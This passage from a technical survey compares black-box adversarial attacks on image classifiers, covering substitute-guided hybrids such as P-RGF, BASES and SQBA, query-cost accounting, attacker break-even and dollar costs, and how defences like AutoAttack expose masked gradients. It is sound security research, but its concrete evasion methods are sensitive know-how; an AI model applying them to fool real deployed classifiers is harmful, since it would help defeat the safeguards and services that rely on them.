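$$\lambda^*=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \alpha^2\le\dfrac{1}{D+2q-2},\\[2mm] 1 & \text{if } \alpha^2\ge\dfrac{2q-1}{D+2q-2},\\[2mm] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\big(\alpha^2(D+2q-2)-1\big)}{2\alpha^2Dq-\alpha^4D(D+2q-2)-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

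The experiments used $q=50$. On Inception-v3, with $D = 268{,}203$, the formula gives $\lambda^*=1$ once the cosine reaches 0.019, an angle of 88.9 degrees. Even a substitute gradient this weakly aligned is useful, because an estimate from 50 random directions has a typical cosine of only 0.014, and the substitute's gradient takes no queries to compute.

If the cosine is below about 0.002, the substitute's gradient is no better than a random direction, so the formula sets $\lambda$ to zero and the attack uses the ordinary estimate. At intermediate cosines, the attack mixes the substitute's gradient with the ordinary estimate. For example, a cosine of 0.01 gives a small $\lambda^*$ of about 0.013.

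The attacker has to measure $\alpha$. One query at a point a small step along $v$ gives the slope of the target's loss in that direction, and dividing this slope by the length of the target's gradient gives the cosine $\alpha$. The attack estimates that length from the slopes along ten random directions and updates the estimate only every tenth step. If the slope along $v$ is negative, the attack reverses $v$.

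The following table shows the mean number of queries for untargeted attacks with a ResNet-152 substitute and a limit of 10,000 queries. All versions succeeded on at least 97.7% of images. The l2 budget was about 16 on Inception-v3, over three times the budget used to test Square Attack, so the query counts aren't comparable with Square Attack's.

| Directions | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
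|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| Guided, $\lambda$ fixed at 0.05 | 1,021 | 624 | 511 |
| Guided, $\lambda$ from the formula | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| Random, low-resolution | 910 | 372 | 429 |
| Guided, low-resolution, $\lambda$ from the formula | 649 | 250 | 232 |

The substitute saves 43% to 61% of the queries when the random directions cover the full image, but 29% to 46% when they come from a 50 × 50 grid. The saving therefore depends on how good the unguided attack already is. In both cases, the saving is largest for ResNet-50, the target most like the substitute.

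The average $\lambda^*$ also fell during the attack, as the two models' gradients became less similar. The substitute helps most in the first steps, which may be why a good starting image provides much of the same benefit.

*Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) describes an attack that moves from an image of the desired class towards the original and takes every gradient from the substitutes. This avoids the 100 queries per gradient used by the query attack it builds on, but the attack then has no estimate of the target's own gradient to correct the substitutes' errors. *Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* treats the gradient at a single point as too little information. Its method uses the substitute's whole loss function as an initial estimate of the target's and corrects that estimate after each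 query.

### Learning from the answers

Each query in a hybrid attack also produces a labelled image, which the attacker can use to retrain the local networks. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, retraining on MNIST raised the direct transfer rate from 60.6% to about 75% and cut AutoZOOM's mean query count from 282 to 194. But on CIFAR-10, it lowered the transfer rate from 65.6% to 19.7% and raised the mean from 276 to 459. Suya's team suspects that the new images were too similar, since each search produces many variations on one photograph. The team didn't try retraining on ImageNet because it required too much computation.

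Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, leave the networks alone and adjust only how much each one counts. Their attack, BASES, gives $N$ substitutes $f_i$ the weights $w_i$, which sum to 1, and runs PGD to find

$$x^*(w)=\arg\min_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\mathcal L\big(f_i(x),t\big)$$

within the perturbation budget, where $t$ is the desired class. The attack then searches for weights whose image fools the target:

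1. Give all the substitutes equal weight, make the image and query the target. Stop if it works.
2. Pick one substitute. Make one image with its weight raised by a fixed step and another with it lowered, rescaling the weights so that they still sum to 1.
3. Query the target with both images and keep the weights that gave the lower loss.
4. Move on to the next substitute, and stop at the first success.

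With 20 substitutes, the search has 20 dimensions instead of the 150,528 of a 224 × 224 colour image. In targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, BASES succeeded on 95.9% of images against VGG-19, with a mean of 3.0 queries. Against DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, it succeeded on over 99%, with a mean of 1.8. GFCS, a hybrid that searches along substitutes' gradients, needed 76 to 101 queries against the same models. P-RGF had almost no targeted success within the 500-query limit, which allows fewer than ten full gradient estimates.

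Part of the success comes from the ensemble, which contained two relatives of VGG-19 (VGG-13 and VGG-16), two relatives of DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101. On VGG-19, the equal-weight image alone succeeded 54% of the time, and 50 queries raised this to 96%. Untargeted attacks took a mean of 1.2 queries, so at least four in five successes came from the first image, before BASES had used any feedback.

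BASES has no other method to fall back on when no mixture of its substitutes produces an image that fools the target. Cai and colleagues compared the weight search with one that used the target's exact gradient and found little difference, which suggests that the choice of substitutes limits the attack more than the search does. Each query also requires a new PGD run, which took 18 seconds with 20 networks on the graphics card they used.

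Another experiment with BASES bears on whether feedback from the target matters. The researchers ran the attack against VGG-19, saved the sequence of images it produced, and sent them in order to six other networks that returned only labels, without using those labels to change the images. Five of the six misclassified almost all the examples as the desired class at some point in the sequence. On the sixth, the vision transformer ViT-L/16, success rose from 18% with the first image to 63% by the end of the sequence. Trying several different images can evidently be effective even when they aren't adjusted to the target.

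### Hybrid attacks with labels only

P-RGF and BASES need the target model's scores. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin) combines a substitute with HopSkipJump, which needs only labels. The resulting attack, SQBA, starts from an image made with the sign of the substitute's gradient and then tries to bring it closer to the original.

SQBA at first takes all its directions from the substitute. It computes the substitute's gradients at several points between the original image and an adversarial example for the substitute. It skips the first fifth of this path because gradients there point along the perturbation, whereas useful directions near a class boundary are roughly perpendicular to it. SQBA then picks the gradient that brings the image closest to the original while the target still misclassifies it.

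When the step that works becomes too small, SQBA treats the substitute as no longer useful and switches to HopSkipJump's estimate from random noise. This is cruder than P-RGF's formula because SQBA never mixes the substitute with the estimate.

Park and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. An attack counted as successful if the perturbation's Euclidean length was at most a tenth of the image's. The table gives success rates at two query limits.

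| Attack | VGG-16, 100 queries | VGG-16, 1,000 queries | EfficientNet-B3, 100 queries | EfficientNet-B3, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 2.2% | 40.8% | 1.7% | 24.6% |
| Sign-OPT | 11.4% | 15.7% | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Guessing Smart, with a substitute | 6.3% | 40.6% | 2.0% | 21.6% |
| SQBA, ResNet-18 substitute | 65.5% | 80.9% | 33.8% | 55.2% |

SQBA has a very large lead over HopSkipJump at 100 queries, but most of it seems to come from starting with a transferred image. Between 100 and 1,000 queries on VGG-16, SQBA gained 15 percentage points, while HopSkipJump gained 39. Starting HopSkipJump from the same transferred image would be a fairer test of SQBA's guided search, but Park and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

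SQBA's advantage shrinks when the substitute is a poor match. Against two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, it led HopSkipJump by only 0.4 and 4.3 points at 1,000 queries.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* uses an idea closer to P-RGF in searches like Sign-OPT. It approximates the part of the true gradient that lies in the space spanned by the substitutes' gradients and some random directions, so both can contribute to one estimate.

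### Guiding Square Attack and evolutionary search

A substitute can also guide attacks that don't estimate gradients. *PriSM* (Ntais and Avgerinos, 2026) presents two such methods. One of them, SGSA, guides Square Attack, which normally places its squares uniformly at random. SGSA computes saliency maps on the substitute to find the regions where changes affect the loss most, then uses the maps at several scales to direct the perturbations.

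TGEA first evolves a population of candidates against the substitute, which takes no queries to the target, and then starts its evolutionary search on the target from that population. This is like starting from a transferred image, but with many candidates instead of one. A varied population may also be more reliable than a single image, since only some of its members have to work on the target.

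Ntais and Avgerinos report that SGSA and TGEA both need 30% to 60% fewer queries than unguided baselines on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. SGSA used the fewest queries, and TGEA had the higher success rate. They describe both as competitive with the best existing hybrids, which is a weaker claim than their claim about unguided baselines.

### The dispute over refinement

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less favourable result for attacks that make images on an ensemble of substitutes and then refine them with a few queries. Across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the queries brought "little to no benefit".

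The most important baseline is a plain ensemble that weights all its networks equally. According to the Brau and colleagues poster, refinement never improved on it. Attackers did better when they kept the weights fixed and used queries only to check for success than when they used the answers to adjust the attack. This fits the BASES experiment with saved images, where repeated attempts worked well without feedback from the target.

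The two papers use different baselines, which explains the apparent contradiction with PriSM. Ntais and Avgerinos test whether adding a substitute to a query attack reduces its queries, while Brau and colleagues test whether adding feedback to a transfer attack raises its success rate. A substitute can halve the number of queries a random search needs even if submitting a plain transferred image would have worked better.

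The attacks differ too. The slides by Brau and colleagues list eight hybrids, including BASES, GFCS and the hybrid batch attack, but not P-RGF, SQBA or either PriSM method. The criticism applies directly to attacks like BASES, which only search over ensemble weights. GFCS and the hybrid batch attack can also search beyond the images that the ensemble suggests, so something else must explain their poor results.

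The query limit could explain the finding that refinement doesn't help. Brau and colleagues are testing the claim that a few queries are enough, whereas the hybrid batch attack needed over 14,000 per image for its targeted attacks on ImageNet. With only a few queries, its search would barely have begun, and its result would depend almost entirely on the initial transfer attack. Feedback clearly helps over thousands of queries, since only 3.4% of the ImageNet images transferred directly but the full attack succeeded on at least 98%. The finding therefore can't extend to searches of that length.

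The choice of substitutes also explains some of the earlier optimism about hybrid attacks. Brau and colleagues found that success dropped sharply when the ensemble came from other model families instead of the target's own. They conclude that similarity to the target accounts for most of the reported gains. BASES supports this conclusion, since each of its three main targets had closely related models among the 20 substitutes. Most of the other hybrid attacks that Brau and colleagues list originally used three or four substitutes.

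For untargeted attacks on ordinary networks, the dispute may matter little in practice. Square Attack averages only 73 queries on ResNet-50, so a 60% reduction would still leave about 29, and the best transfer attacks usually fool other convolutional networks with a single image. Guidance could save more queries in targeted attacks and under small budgets, where transfer often fails and unguided searches are long.

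To isolate the benefit of guidance after a transfer has failed, a study would need to run a guided and an unguided search from the same failed image, with the same query limit and with substitutes unrelated to the target. Neither PriSM's comparison with unguided search nor TransferBench's comparison with plain ensembles does this. The closest evidence is from the hybrid batch attack, which needed 21% to 31% fewer queries on ImageNet images that didn't transfer when it started from the failed image, using ResNet and VGG substitutes for a DenseNet target. But the search was unguided from either starting point, so this result measures the benefit of starting from the failed image, not of guidance.

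## Query counts on one scale

Andriushchenko and colleagues published mean query counts for Square Attack ranging from 31, for an untargeted attack on VGG-16, to 4,584, for a targeted attack on Inception-v3, both with an l-infinity budget of 0.05. The algorithm is almost the same in both, so nearly all of this 150-fold difference comes from the test conditions. Conditions usually differ between papers too, so raw counts from different papers don't show which attack is better.

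### Conditions that change the count

The choice of norm has a large effect on query counts. On Inception-v3, Square Attack averages 197 queries with an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and 1,100 with an l2 budget of 5. Even two l2 results may not be comparable, since Zheng and colleagues use an l2 budget of 3, while the tests of P-RGF on Inception-v3 allowed about 16.

The perturbation budget can decide whether an attack succeeds on an image. Zheng and colleagues found that Square Attack, given 10,000 queries per image, succeeded against ResNet-50 on 31% of images at an l-infinity budget of 1/255 and on all of them at 32/255.

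The term "targeted" also covers several tasks, which differ in how the target class is chosen. Ilyas and colleagues drew it at random, while the hybrid batch attack used a class with a very low probability. Zheng and colleagues ranked the classes by the target model's score for the original image and chose the middle one.

Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet photographs to widths between 32 and 400 pixels and found that attacks succeeded less often on the smaller ones. A fixed l-infinity budget limits the change to each value separately, so an image with more values allows a longer total perturbation. At the same budget, the longest possible perturbation is seven times as long for a 224-pixel image as for a 32-pixel image, and a third longer for a 299-pixel image than for a 224-pixel image.

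Researchers also have to decide how to treat images that the target already misclassifies. In one chart, Zheng and colleagues record zero queries for images that a score-based attack can't start from, which are apparently the misclassified ones. ResNet-50 gets about 24% of ImageNet images wrong, so averaging the charted values would give a figure about a quarter too low. The means that Zheng and colleagues report cover only successful attacks.

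The choice of test images matters less if there are enough of them. Zheng and colleagues repeated their tests on five random sets of 1,000 images, one per class, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. But individual images varied widely. For some, every attack failed or a very large number of queries was needed, and plots of the class regions suggested that these images lay far from any boundary. A mean over 100 images, the number in GenAttack's ImageNet test, has about three times the sampling error of a mean over 1,000.

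### Charging for failed searches

The treatment of failures is the easiest difference to correct. Suppose an attack succeeds on a share $s$ of the images, with a mean of $m$ queries per success, and each failed search uses the full limit of $L$ queries. For every success there are $(1-s)/s$ failures, so the cost per success is

$$c = m + \frac{1-s}{s}\,L .$$

The table applies this to the l2 tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, with a perturbation budget of 5 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the failure rate, the published mean query count and the number of queries per success.

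| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 7.1% / 1,100 / 1,864 | 0.7% / 616 / 686 | 0.8% / 377 / 458 |
| Bandits | 9.8% / 1,486 / 2,572 | 6.8% / 939 / 1,669 | 10.2% / 511 / 1,647 |
| SimBA | 35.5% / 651 / 6,155 | 12.7% / 582 / 2,037 | 7.9% / 452 / 1,310 |

On Inception-v3, SimBA has the lowest published mean query count but uses by far the most queries per success. On ResNet-50, its mean is slightly lower than Square Attack's, but it uses three times as many queries per success.

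Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected the mean query counts by keeping only the images that all three attacks succeeded on. On Inception-v3, the corrected means are 352 queries for Square Attack and 647 for SimBA. Square Attack also needs about half as many queries as SimBA on the other two networks.

SimBA's mean falls only from 651 to 647, so the shared images must include nearly all of its successes. Square Attack's mean falls by two-thirds because the comparison drops the harder images that only it, or only it and Bandits, could solve. If the shared images make up 64.5% of the total, which is SimBA's success rate, Square Attack averaged about 2,800 queries on its remaining successes.

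The number of queries per success depends on the assumption that failed attacks use the full query limit. SimBA's success rate stops rising once its perturbation reaches the size limit, so an attacker could stop unsuccessful searches early. If they could stop after about 2,200 queries without losing any successes, SimBA would match Square Attack's queries per success on Inception-v3. It would still fail on over a third of the images, which matters to an attacker who needs to succeed on particular images.

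A simpler correction, which Zheng and colleagues use to compare networks, divides the mean by the success rate. That amounts to charging each failure only as much as an average success, because

$$\frac{m}{s} = m + \frac{1-s}{s}\,m .$$

On Inception-v3, the ratio is 1,184 for Square Attack and 1,009 for SimBA, so SimBA still needs fewer queries by this measure. The ratio therefore corrects too little when failed searches use many more queries than successful ones.

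### Attacks with and without scores

Two earlier sets of results can go on the same scale because both cover untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The score-based figures come from Andriushchenko and colleagues, and the label-only figures come from Wang and colleagues, who used their own sample of 1,000 images.

| Attack | Answers used | Success rate | Mean queries | Cost per success |
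|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Scores | 100% | 73 | 73 |
| SignHunter | Scores | 99.9% | 129 | 139 |
| Bandits | Scores | 98.6% | 727 | 869 |
| ADBA-md | Labels | 99.5% | 686 | 736 |
| RayS | Labels | 98.8% | 1,244 | 1,365 |
| Sign-OPT | Labels | 22.5% | 3,042 | 37,486 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 12.7% | 1,220 | 69,960 |

The best label-only attack needs about ten times as many queries as the best score-based attack. Choosing the wrong label-only attack raises the query count by far more than that. ADBA-md, which uses only labels, does slightly better than Bandits, which uses scores.

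Sign-OPT's figure is unfavorable because an l-infinity budget doesn't suit the attack. In the Sign-OPT paper's own l2 tests on ResNet-50, half the images had a distortion below 3.0 after 30,000 queries each, which works out to 60,000 queries per success. This is an upper limit, since an attacker could stop each search as soon as the distortion fell below 3.0.

GenAttack doesn't belong in the table. It makes targeted attacks, and Alzantot and colleagues reported median query counts, which can't be converted to queries per success.

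Seeing only labels instead of scores is a bigger handicap in targeted attacks. Suya and colleagues put the success rate of the best label-only attack at 20% with 10,000 queries per attempt, while attacks with full scores succeeded almost every time. At that rate, the four failures for each success use 40,000 queries.

When the target model returned a score for only its top class, Suya and colleagues' adapted Square Attack succeeded in just over 30% of targeted attacks with a limit of 100,000 queries. It still mostly did worse than SignFlip, which ignores the score and keeps the desired class as the top prediction throughout. Suya and colleagues also tried to make label-only attacks use the score, but their preliminary experiments suggested that this is not straightforward.

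For now, an attacker with top-k scores should expect to need about as many queries as one who sees only labels. How much this matters depends on how many classes the service covers and how many scores it returns. Suya and colleagues noted in 2023 that Clarifai returned scores for at most 200 classes, while Google's label set had tens of thousands.

### Rankings under common limits

The tables above still combine results from different research groups. BlackboxBench runs 16 score-based and 13 label-only attacks in one code base, on the same images and with the same perturbation budgets and query limits. Its l-infinity budget is 0.03, and its query limit is 10,000 for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. Zheng and colleagues chose the higher limit because most targeted attacks would otherwise fail on every image.

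Shared conditions suit some attacks better than others. Most attacks run under both norms, including some designed for only one. Zheng and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original papers where there were any, and chose the rest themselves.

Among the score-based attacks, Square Attack leads the random searches and SignHunter leads the gradient estimators. Four attacks that use a substitute model (MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack) reach high success rates with fewer queries than either. MCG ranks first, with P-RGF close behind. MCG adapts a perturbation generator to the image under attack and retrains its substitute on earlier queries, then passes the generator's output to an ordinary query attack.

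Zheng and colleagues conclude that these four attacks do better than the others at every perturbation budget. Their figures don't quite support this at the smallest budget, 1/255, where MCG and Square Attack tie for the best success rate, 31%. A substitute's main advantage there would have to be that it needs fewer queries. But at that success rate, failed searches alone would use about 22,000 queries per success, so savings on the successful searches would hardly affect the total.

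The label-only ranking agrees with the ResNet-50 table. In untargeted l-infinity attacks, random searches needed clearly fewer queries than gradient estimators. RayS and SignFlip shrank the perturbation quickly, while OPT and Sign-OPT still had large perturbations after many queries. Zheng and colleagues measured these perturbations by mean squared error. This metric depends on Euclidean length, so if anything it should favour Sign-OPT.

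CISA performed best overall and reduced the perturbation fastest at low query counts. It uses a substitute model to create its first adversarial image, then samples more heavily where the target seems sensitive to noise. It also adjusts its step size after each query.

### Newer networks

Most attacks had more trouble with ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T than with ResNet-50 and VGG-19, but a network's age is a poor predictor of how hard it is to attack. Using the ratio of mean queries to success rate, Zheng and colleagues found the much older Inception-v3 about as hard to attack as the two newer networks, and sometimes harder for Sign-OPT, Bandits, Parsimonious and AdvFlow. The ratio gives too little weight to failed attacks, so it probably understates the difference in difficulty between networks wherever the harder ones cause more attacks to fail.

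The explanation that class boundaries are smoother is based on plots of two-dimensional slices through the space of images. Each slice passes through three random photographs and shows only the ten classes with the highest scores. The slices for ResNet-50 and VGG-19 look fragmented, but a few slices can't represent a 150,528-dimensional space very well.

Accuracy could also explain part of the pattern. VGG-19 classifies 74% of ImageNet images correctly, ResNet-50 76%, Inception-v3 77% and ViT-B/16 81%. A more accurate network may place more images far from the decision boundary, where attacks need more queries. With so few networks, the benchmark can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of architecture.

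### Giving every attack the same substitute

BlackboxBench gives substitutes to only some attacks, so it can't show whether MCG beats Square Attack because it searches better or because it has extra information. Suya and colleagues tested a similarly unequal comparison. The developers of ODS-RGF, an attack that takes its search directions from substitutes, had compared it with Square Attack, which had no substitute.

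Suya and colleagues gave both attacks the same four substitutes. Their version, Hybrid-Square, first makes an adversarial example on the substitutes and submits it. It runs Square Attack only if that example fails.

| Attack | Uses the four substitutes | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

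Square Attack went from needing nearly twice as many queries as ODS-RGF to less than a tenth as many. If the images that failed to transfer took 2,317 queries on average, about 95% of all images must have transferred at the first attempt. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the transfer attack, as in several of the hybrids that TransferBench examined.

Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks only under the same assumptions about what the attacker has. If one attack uses extra resources, they recommend first adapting the older attacks to use them too.

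### How many images repay a trained substitute

An attacker who has to train a substitute on the target's answers pays for it before attacking any image. Suppose training takes $S$ queries and each transferred image then takes one, while a direct search takes $q$ queries per image. If both succeed equally often, the totals for $n$ images are equal when $S+n=nq$, or

$$n = \frac{S}{q-1} .$$

For example, a substitute that starts from 100 images and doubles its set six times needs $S=6{,}400$ queries, and Square Attack averages $q=73$ queries per image on ResNet-50. With these values, the substitute uses fewer queries in total after $6{,}400/72$, or about 89 images. This is only an illustration, because the 6,400 queries trained a substitute for handwritten digits, while Square Attack's mean was measured on ImageNet. That many queries would not produce a good ImageNet substitute.

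The next table varies both numbers. The columns use the query counts for Square Attack (untargeted, on ResNet-50), ADBA-md (label-only, on ResNet-50) and Square Attack (targeted, on Inception-v3). The larger training query counts are typical of substitutes for small colour images. The entries are numbers of images, still assuming equal success.

| Queries to train the substitute | Search costs 73 | Search costs 736 | Search costs 4,584 |
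|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 89 | 9 | 2 |
| 150,000 | 2,084 | 205 | 33 |
| 10 million | 138,889 | 13,606 | 2,182 |

Training a substitute for untargeted attacks is hard to justify when a good score-based attack is available. Substitutes look much better when the search needs many queries, but targeted attacks, which need the most queries, are also where transfer fails most often.

To allow for failed transfers, suppose that a share $t$ of the images transfers and that the attacker searches directly for the rest. The attacker then pays $S+n+n(1-t)q$ queries in total, which equals $nq$ when

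$$n = \frac{S}{tq-1} .$$

With the first example's numbers, a transfer rate of 50% raises the break-even point from 89 images to 181, and a rate of 10% raises it to 1,016. At or below a rate of $1/q$, here about 1.4%, there is no break-even point, because the attempted transfers use at least as many queries as they save.

This formula overstates the substitute's savings, because images that transfer also tend to need fewer queries in a gradient-free search. In the MNIST tests of the hybrid batch attack, AutoZOOM's averages imply about 640 queries for the images that transferred, or 40% of the mean for all images. If the same proportion held in the example, each successful transfer would save only about 29 queries, and the break-even point at a 50% transfer rate would rise to about 470 images.

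An independent substitute is trained without querying the target, so $S=0$. For an attacker who can query the target, trying a transferred image first lowers the expected number of queries whenever its chance of success is greater than one divided by the number of queries a search would take. If the search takes hundreds of queries, a transfer rate of 1% or 2% is enough.

Queries per success can make transfer attacks look better than they are. An attack that succeeds on 10% of images with one query each averages ten queries per success, far below Square Attack's 73, but it leaves 90% of the images unsolved. That may suit someone who needs any ten adversarial examples from a large collection, but the success rate matters more to someone who needs to change the label of one particular photograph.

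### Computing time

Query counts leave out the computing done on the attacker's own machine. Square Attack does very little there, since nearly all its computing takes place in the target model, whereas transfer attacks run every gradient step locally.

Suya and colleagues compared 11 transfer attacks in targeted tests on DenseNet-201, first with a limit of 100 iterations and then with a limit of 30 minutes per batch of images. After 100 iterations, SMI-FGSM, which uses a spatial form of momentum, did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM, which combines ordinary momentum with random resizing. But MIDI-FGSM ran almost twice as fast, so it did better when both had equal time.

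The gap between MIDI-FGSM and Admix-FGSM, which mixes parts of other photographs into the image, was also wider when both attacks ran for the same amount of time. MIDI-FGSM reached its best success rate in less time than Admix-FGSM needed for 40 iterations. An attacker who compared the methods by iteration count, as is usual, could choose a slower and less successful attack.

Running time depends on the hardware and the quality of the code, and Suya and colleagues acknowledge that counting operations has advantages. They chose time because it is closer to what an attacker has to budget for. They found that the ranking of query attacks can change when local running time is used instead of query count, and they recommend reporting both.

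When a company ships its model to users' devices inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the weights, queries take the attacker little besides computing time. Suya and colleagues give this as the clearest example of unlimited queries, because the attacker owns the hardware and no one can charge for queries or notice a suspicious pattern in them.

### Money

The table below gives the dollar cost per successful attack at $2.40 per thousand queries, the rate Ilyas and colleagues quoted in 2018. The first three rows are for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, and the fourth is for a targeted attack on Inception-v3.

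| Attack | Queries per success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 73 | $0.18 |
| ADBA-md | 736 | $1.77 |
| Sign-OPT, l-infinity budget | 37,486 | $90 |
| Square Attack, targeted | 4,584 | $11 |

All these amounts are proportional to the price. Most of these attacks cost too little per image to deter a determined attacker. Rate limits and the risk of detection may matter more. Suya and colleagues list both, alongside price, as reasons to save queries.

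As long as queries are the only expense, their price has no effect on the break-even point, because it multiplies both sides equally. Computing changes this. Let $p$ be the price of a query, $C$ the cost of the computing needed to train the substitute, and $a$ the computing cost of making one transferred image. If transfer and search succeed equally often and the search's local computing is negligible, the break-even point is

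$$n = \frac{pS+C}{p(q-1)-a} .$$

Suppose training costs $100 in computing and a graphics card costs $1 an hour. Making an image on BASES's 20 networks took 18 seconds, which would cost half a cent, about as much as two queries. With $S=6{,}400$ and $q=73$, the break-even point rises from 89 images to about 690.

If the price of queries fell to a tenth, the attacker would need to attack about 8,300 images to recover the cost of the substitute. Below about seven cents per thousand queries, a gradient-free search would cost less than making the transferred image, even if the substitute were free. These computing costs are assumptions, and a single small network would produce transferred images much more cheaply.

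Suya and colleagues cite Apruzzese and colleagues, who analyzed real attacks and found that attackers prefer effective methods that take little effort and are easy to automate. These attackers care about the total effort of completing an attack, which is harder to measure than queries or iterations. Running a standard transfer attack from a public pretrained network takes little preparation, while training a substitute requires collecting images and choosing an architecture before the first attack can begin.

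## How defences change the comparison

The query counts so far come mostly from undefended networks, and defences raise them unevenly. Some networks have misleading gradients but are still easy to attack by random search, while the best adversarially trained networks resist nearly all transferred images and most searches. Other defences leave the network unchanged but make querying slower, noisier or riskier, which matters little to an attacker who submits a single image.

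### Masked gradients

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack with l2-bounded perturbations on an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained to resist l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. Masked gradients were already known to make PGD less effective in this setting. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of images the network still classifies correctly after the attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Each black-box attack had 10,000 queries per image.

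| Attack | l2 budget 2.0 | l2 budget 2.5 | l2 budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 random start (white-box) | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 random starts (white-box) | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.5, a single run of Square Attack leaves 2.4% of images correctly classified, compared with 36.0% for PGD with 100 restarts. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for about a third of the images, even though it had access to the model's weights and Square Attack had only its scores. The large gain from restarts suggests that following the gradient from one starting point seldom reaches an adversarial example even when one exists.

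SignHunter fails for a different reason. It changes every pixel by the same amount, so on a 28 × 28 image a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 2.5 can change each pixel by only 2.5/28, or about 0.09. That is well within the range the network was trained to resist. Square Attack's l2 version can concentrate a perturbation of the same length on a few pixels, and changing six pixels from black to white requires a length of only about 2.45.

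Two other defences, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, gave a similar result. On MNIST, with an l-infinity budget of 0.3, one run of PGD left robust accuracies of 62.4% and 70.6%, respectively. Earlier researchers had broken both defences by restarting PGD up to 10,000 times, which reduced the accuracies to 4.1% and 5.0%. A single run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries reduced them to 6.1% and 2.6%. On CIFAR-10, PGD with 100 restarts did slightly better than Square Attack against both defences.

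Random search finds far fewer adversarial examples when training has removed most of them. The network by Madry and colleagues kept 88.25% accuracy against Square Attack under the l-infinity budget of 0.3 that it was trained for, close to the 88.13% it kept against the best white-box attack. Square Attack needed 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image, to reach that result. On a network trained with TRADES, a method that balances accuracy against robustness, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the previous best attack.

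### AutoAttack

These results made Square Attack useful for checking defences, even when the evaluator has the model's weights. In 2020 Croce and Hein included it in AutoAttack, a suite that researchers can run without tuning it to each defence. AutoAttack also contains two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Only Square Attack uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, Square Attack was stronger than the white-box attacks on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein evaluated.

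AutoAttack is now a standard test, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank defended models. It can expose masked gradients, as a recent example shows. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, rewarding the network when it guessed the right class. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5.00% for the same network trained normally. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by only about two points, but training took 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100.

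Most of the advantage disappeared under AutoAttack. The table shows accuracy after each component, for networks with and without adversarial training.

| Training | First PGD version | Second PGD version | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15.42% | 13.58% | 13.58% | 11.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.71% | 13.73% | 13.73% | 11.96% |
| Normal, adversarial | 24.87% | 21.77% | 21.77% | 19.55% |
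| Reinforcement learning, adversarial | 36.27% | 35.40% | 35.40% | 32.41% |

The figures never rise from left to right, and the second and third columns are identical, so each attack probably ran only on images where the previous ones had failed. In that case, Square Attack fooled the networks on another 2% to 3% of images after all the gradient attacks. The PGD test and AutoAttack may have used different perturbation budgets, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of training under AutoAttack.

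Transfer attacks exposed the same weakness. The reinforcement-trained network kept about 49% accuracy on adversarial examples that Zou and colleagues made with its own gradients, but only 8.29% on examples made with the normally trained network. An attack that didn't need the network's weights was therefore far more effective than one that used them to compute gradients.

The gradients measured during PGD suggest why. On the normally trained network, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the steps built on one another. On the reinforcement-trained network, the similarity was about −0.2 and the gradients were much smaller. Adding adversarial training to the reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the transferred examples to 30.88%.

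### Rounding, compression and reconstruction

A defence can also alter each image before the model classifies it. Rounding pixel values to fewer levels or compressing the image as a JPEG can remove small perturbations, and both mask gradients. Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack against these defences and against total variance minimisation, which drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. The table gives the targeted success rate and median number of queries, along with the undefended results.

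| Defence | l-infinity budget | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 96.5% / 804 | 100% / 11,081 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 93% / 2,796 | 95% / 16,301 |
| JPEG compression | 0.15 | 88% / 3,541 | 89% / 23,822 |
| Randomised reconstruction | 0.15 | 70% / 188,416 | – |

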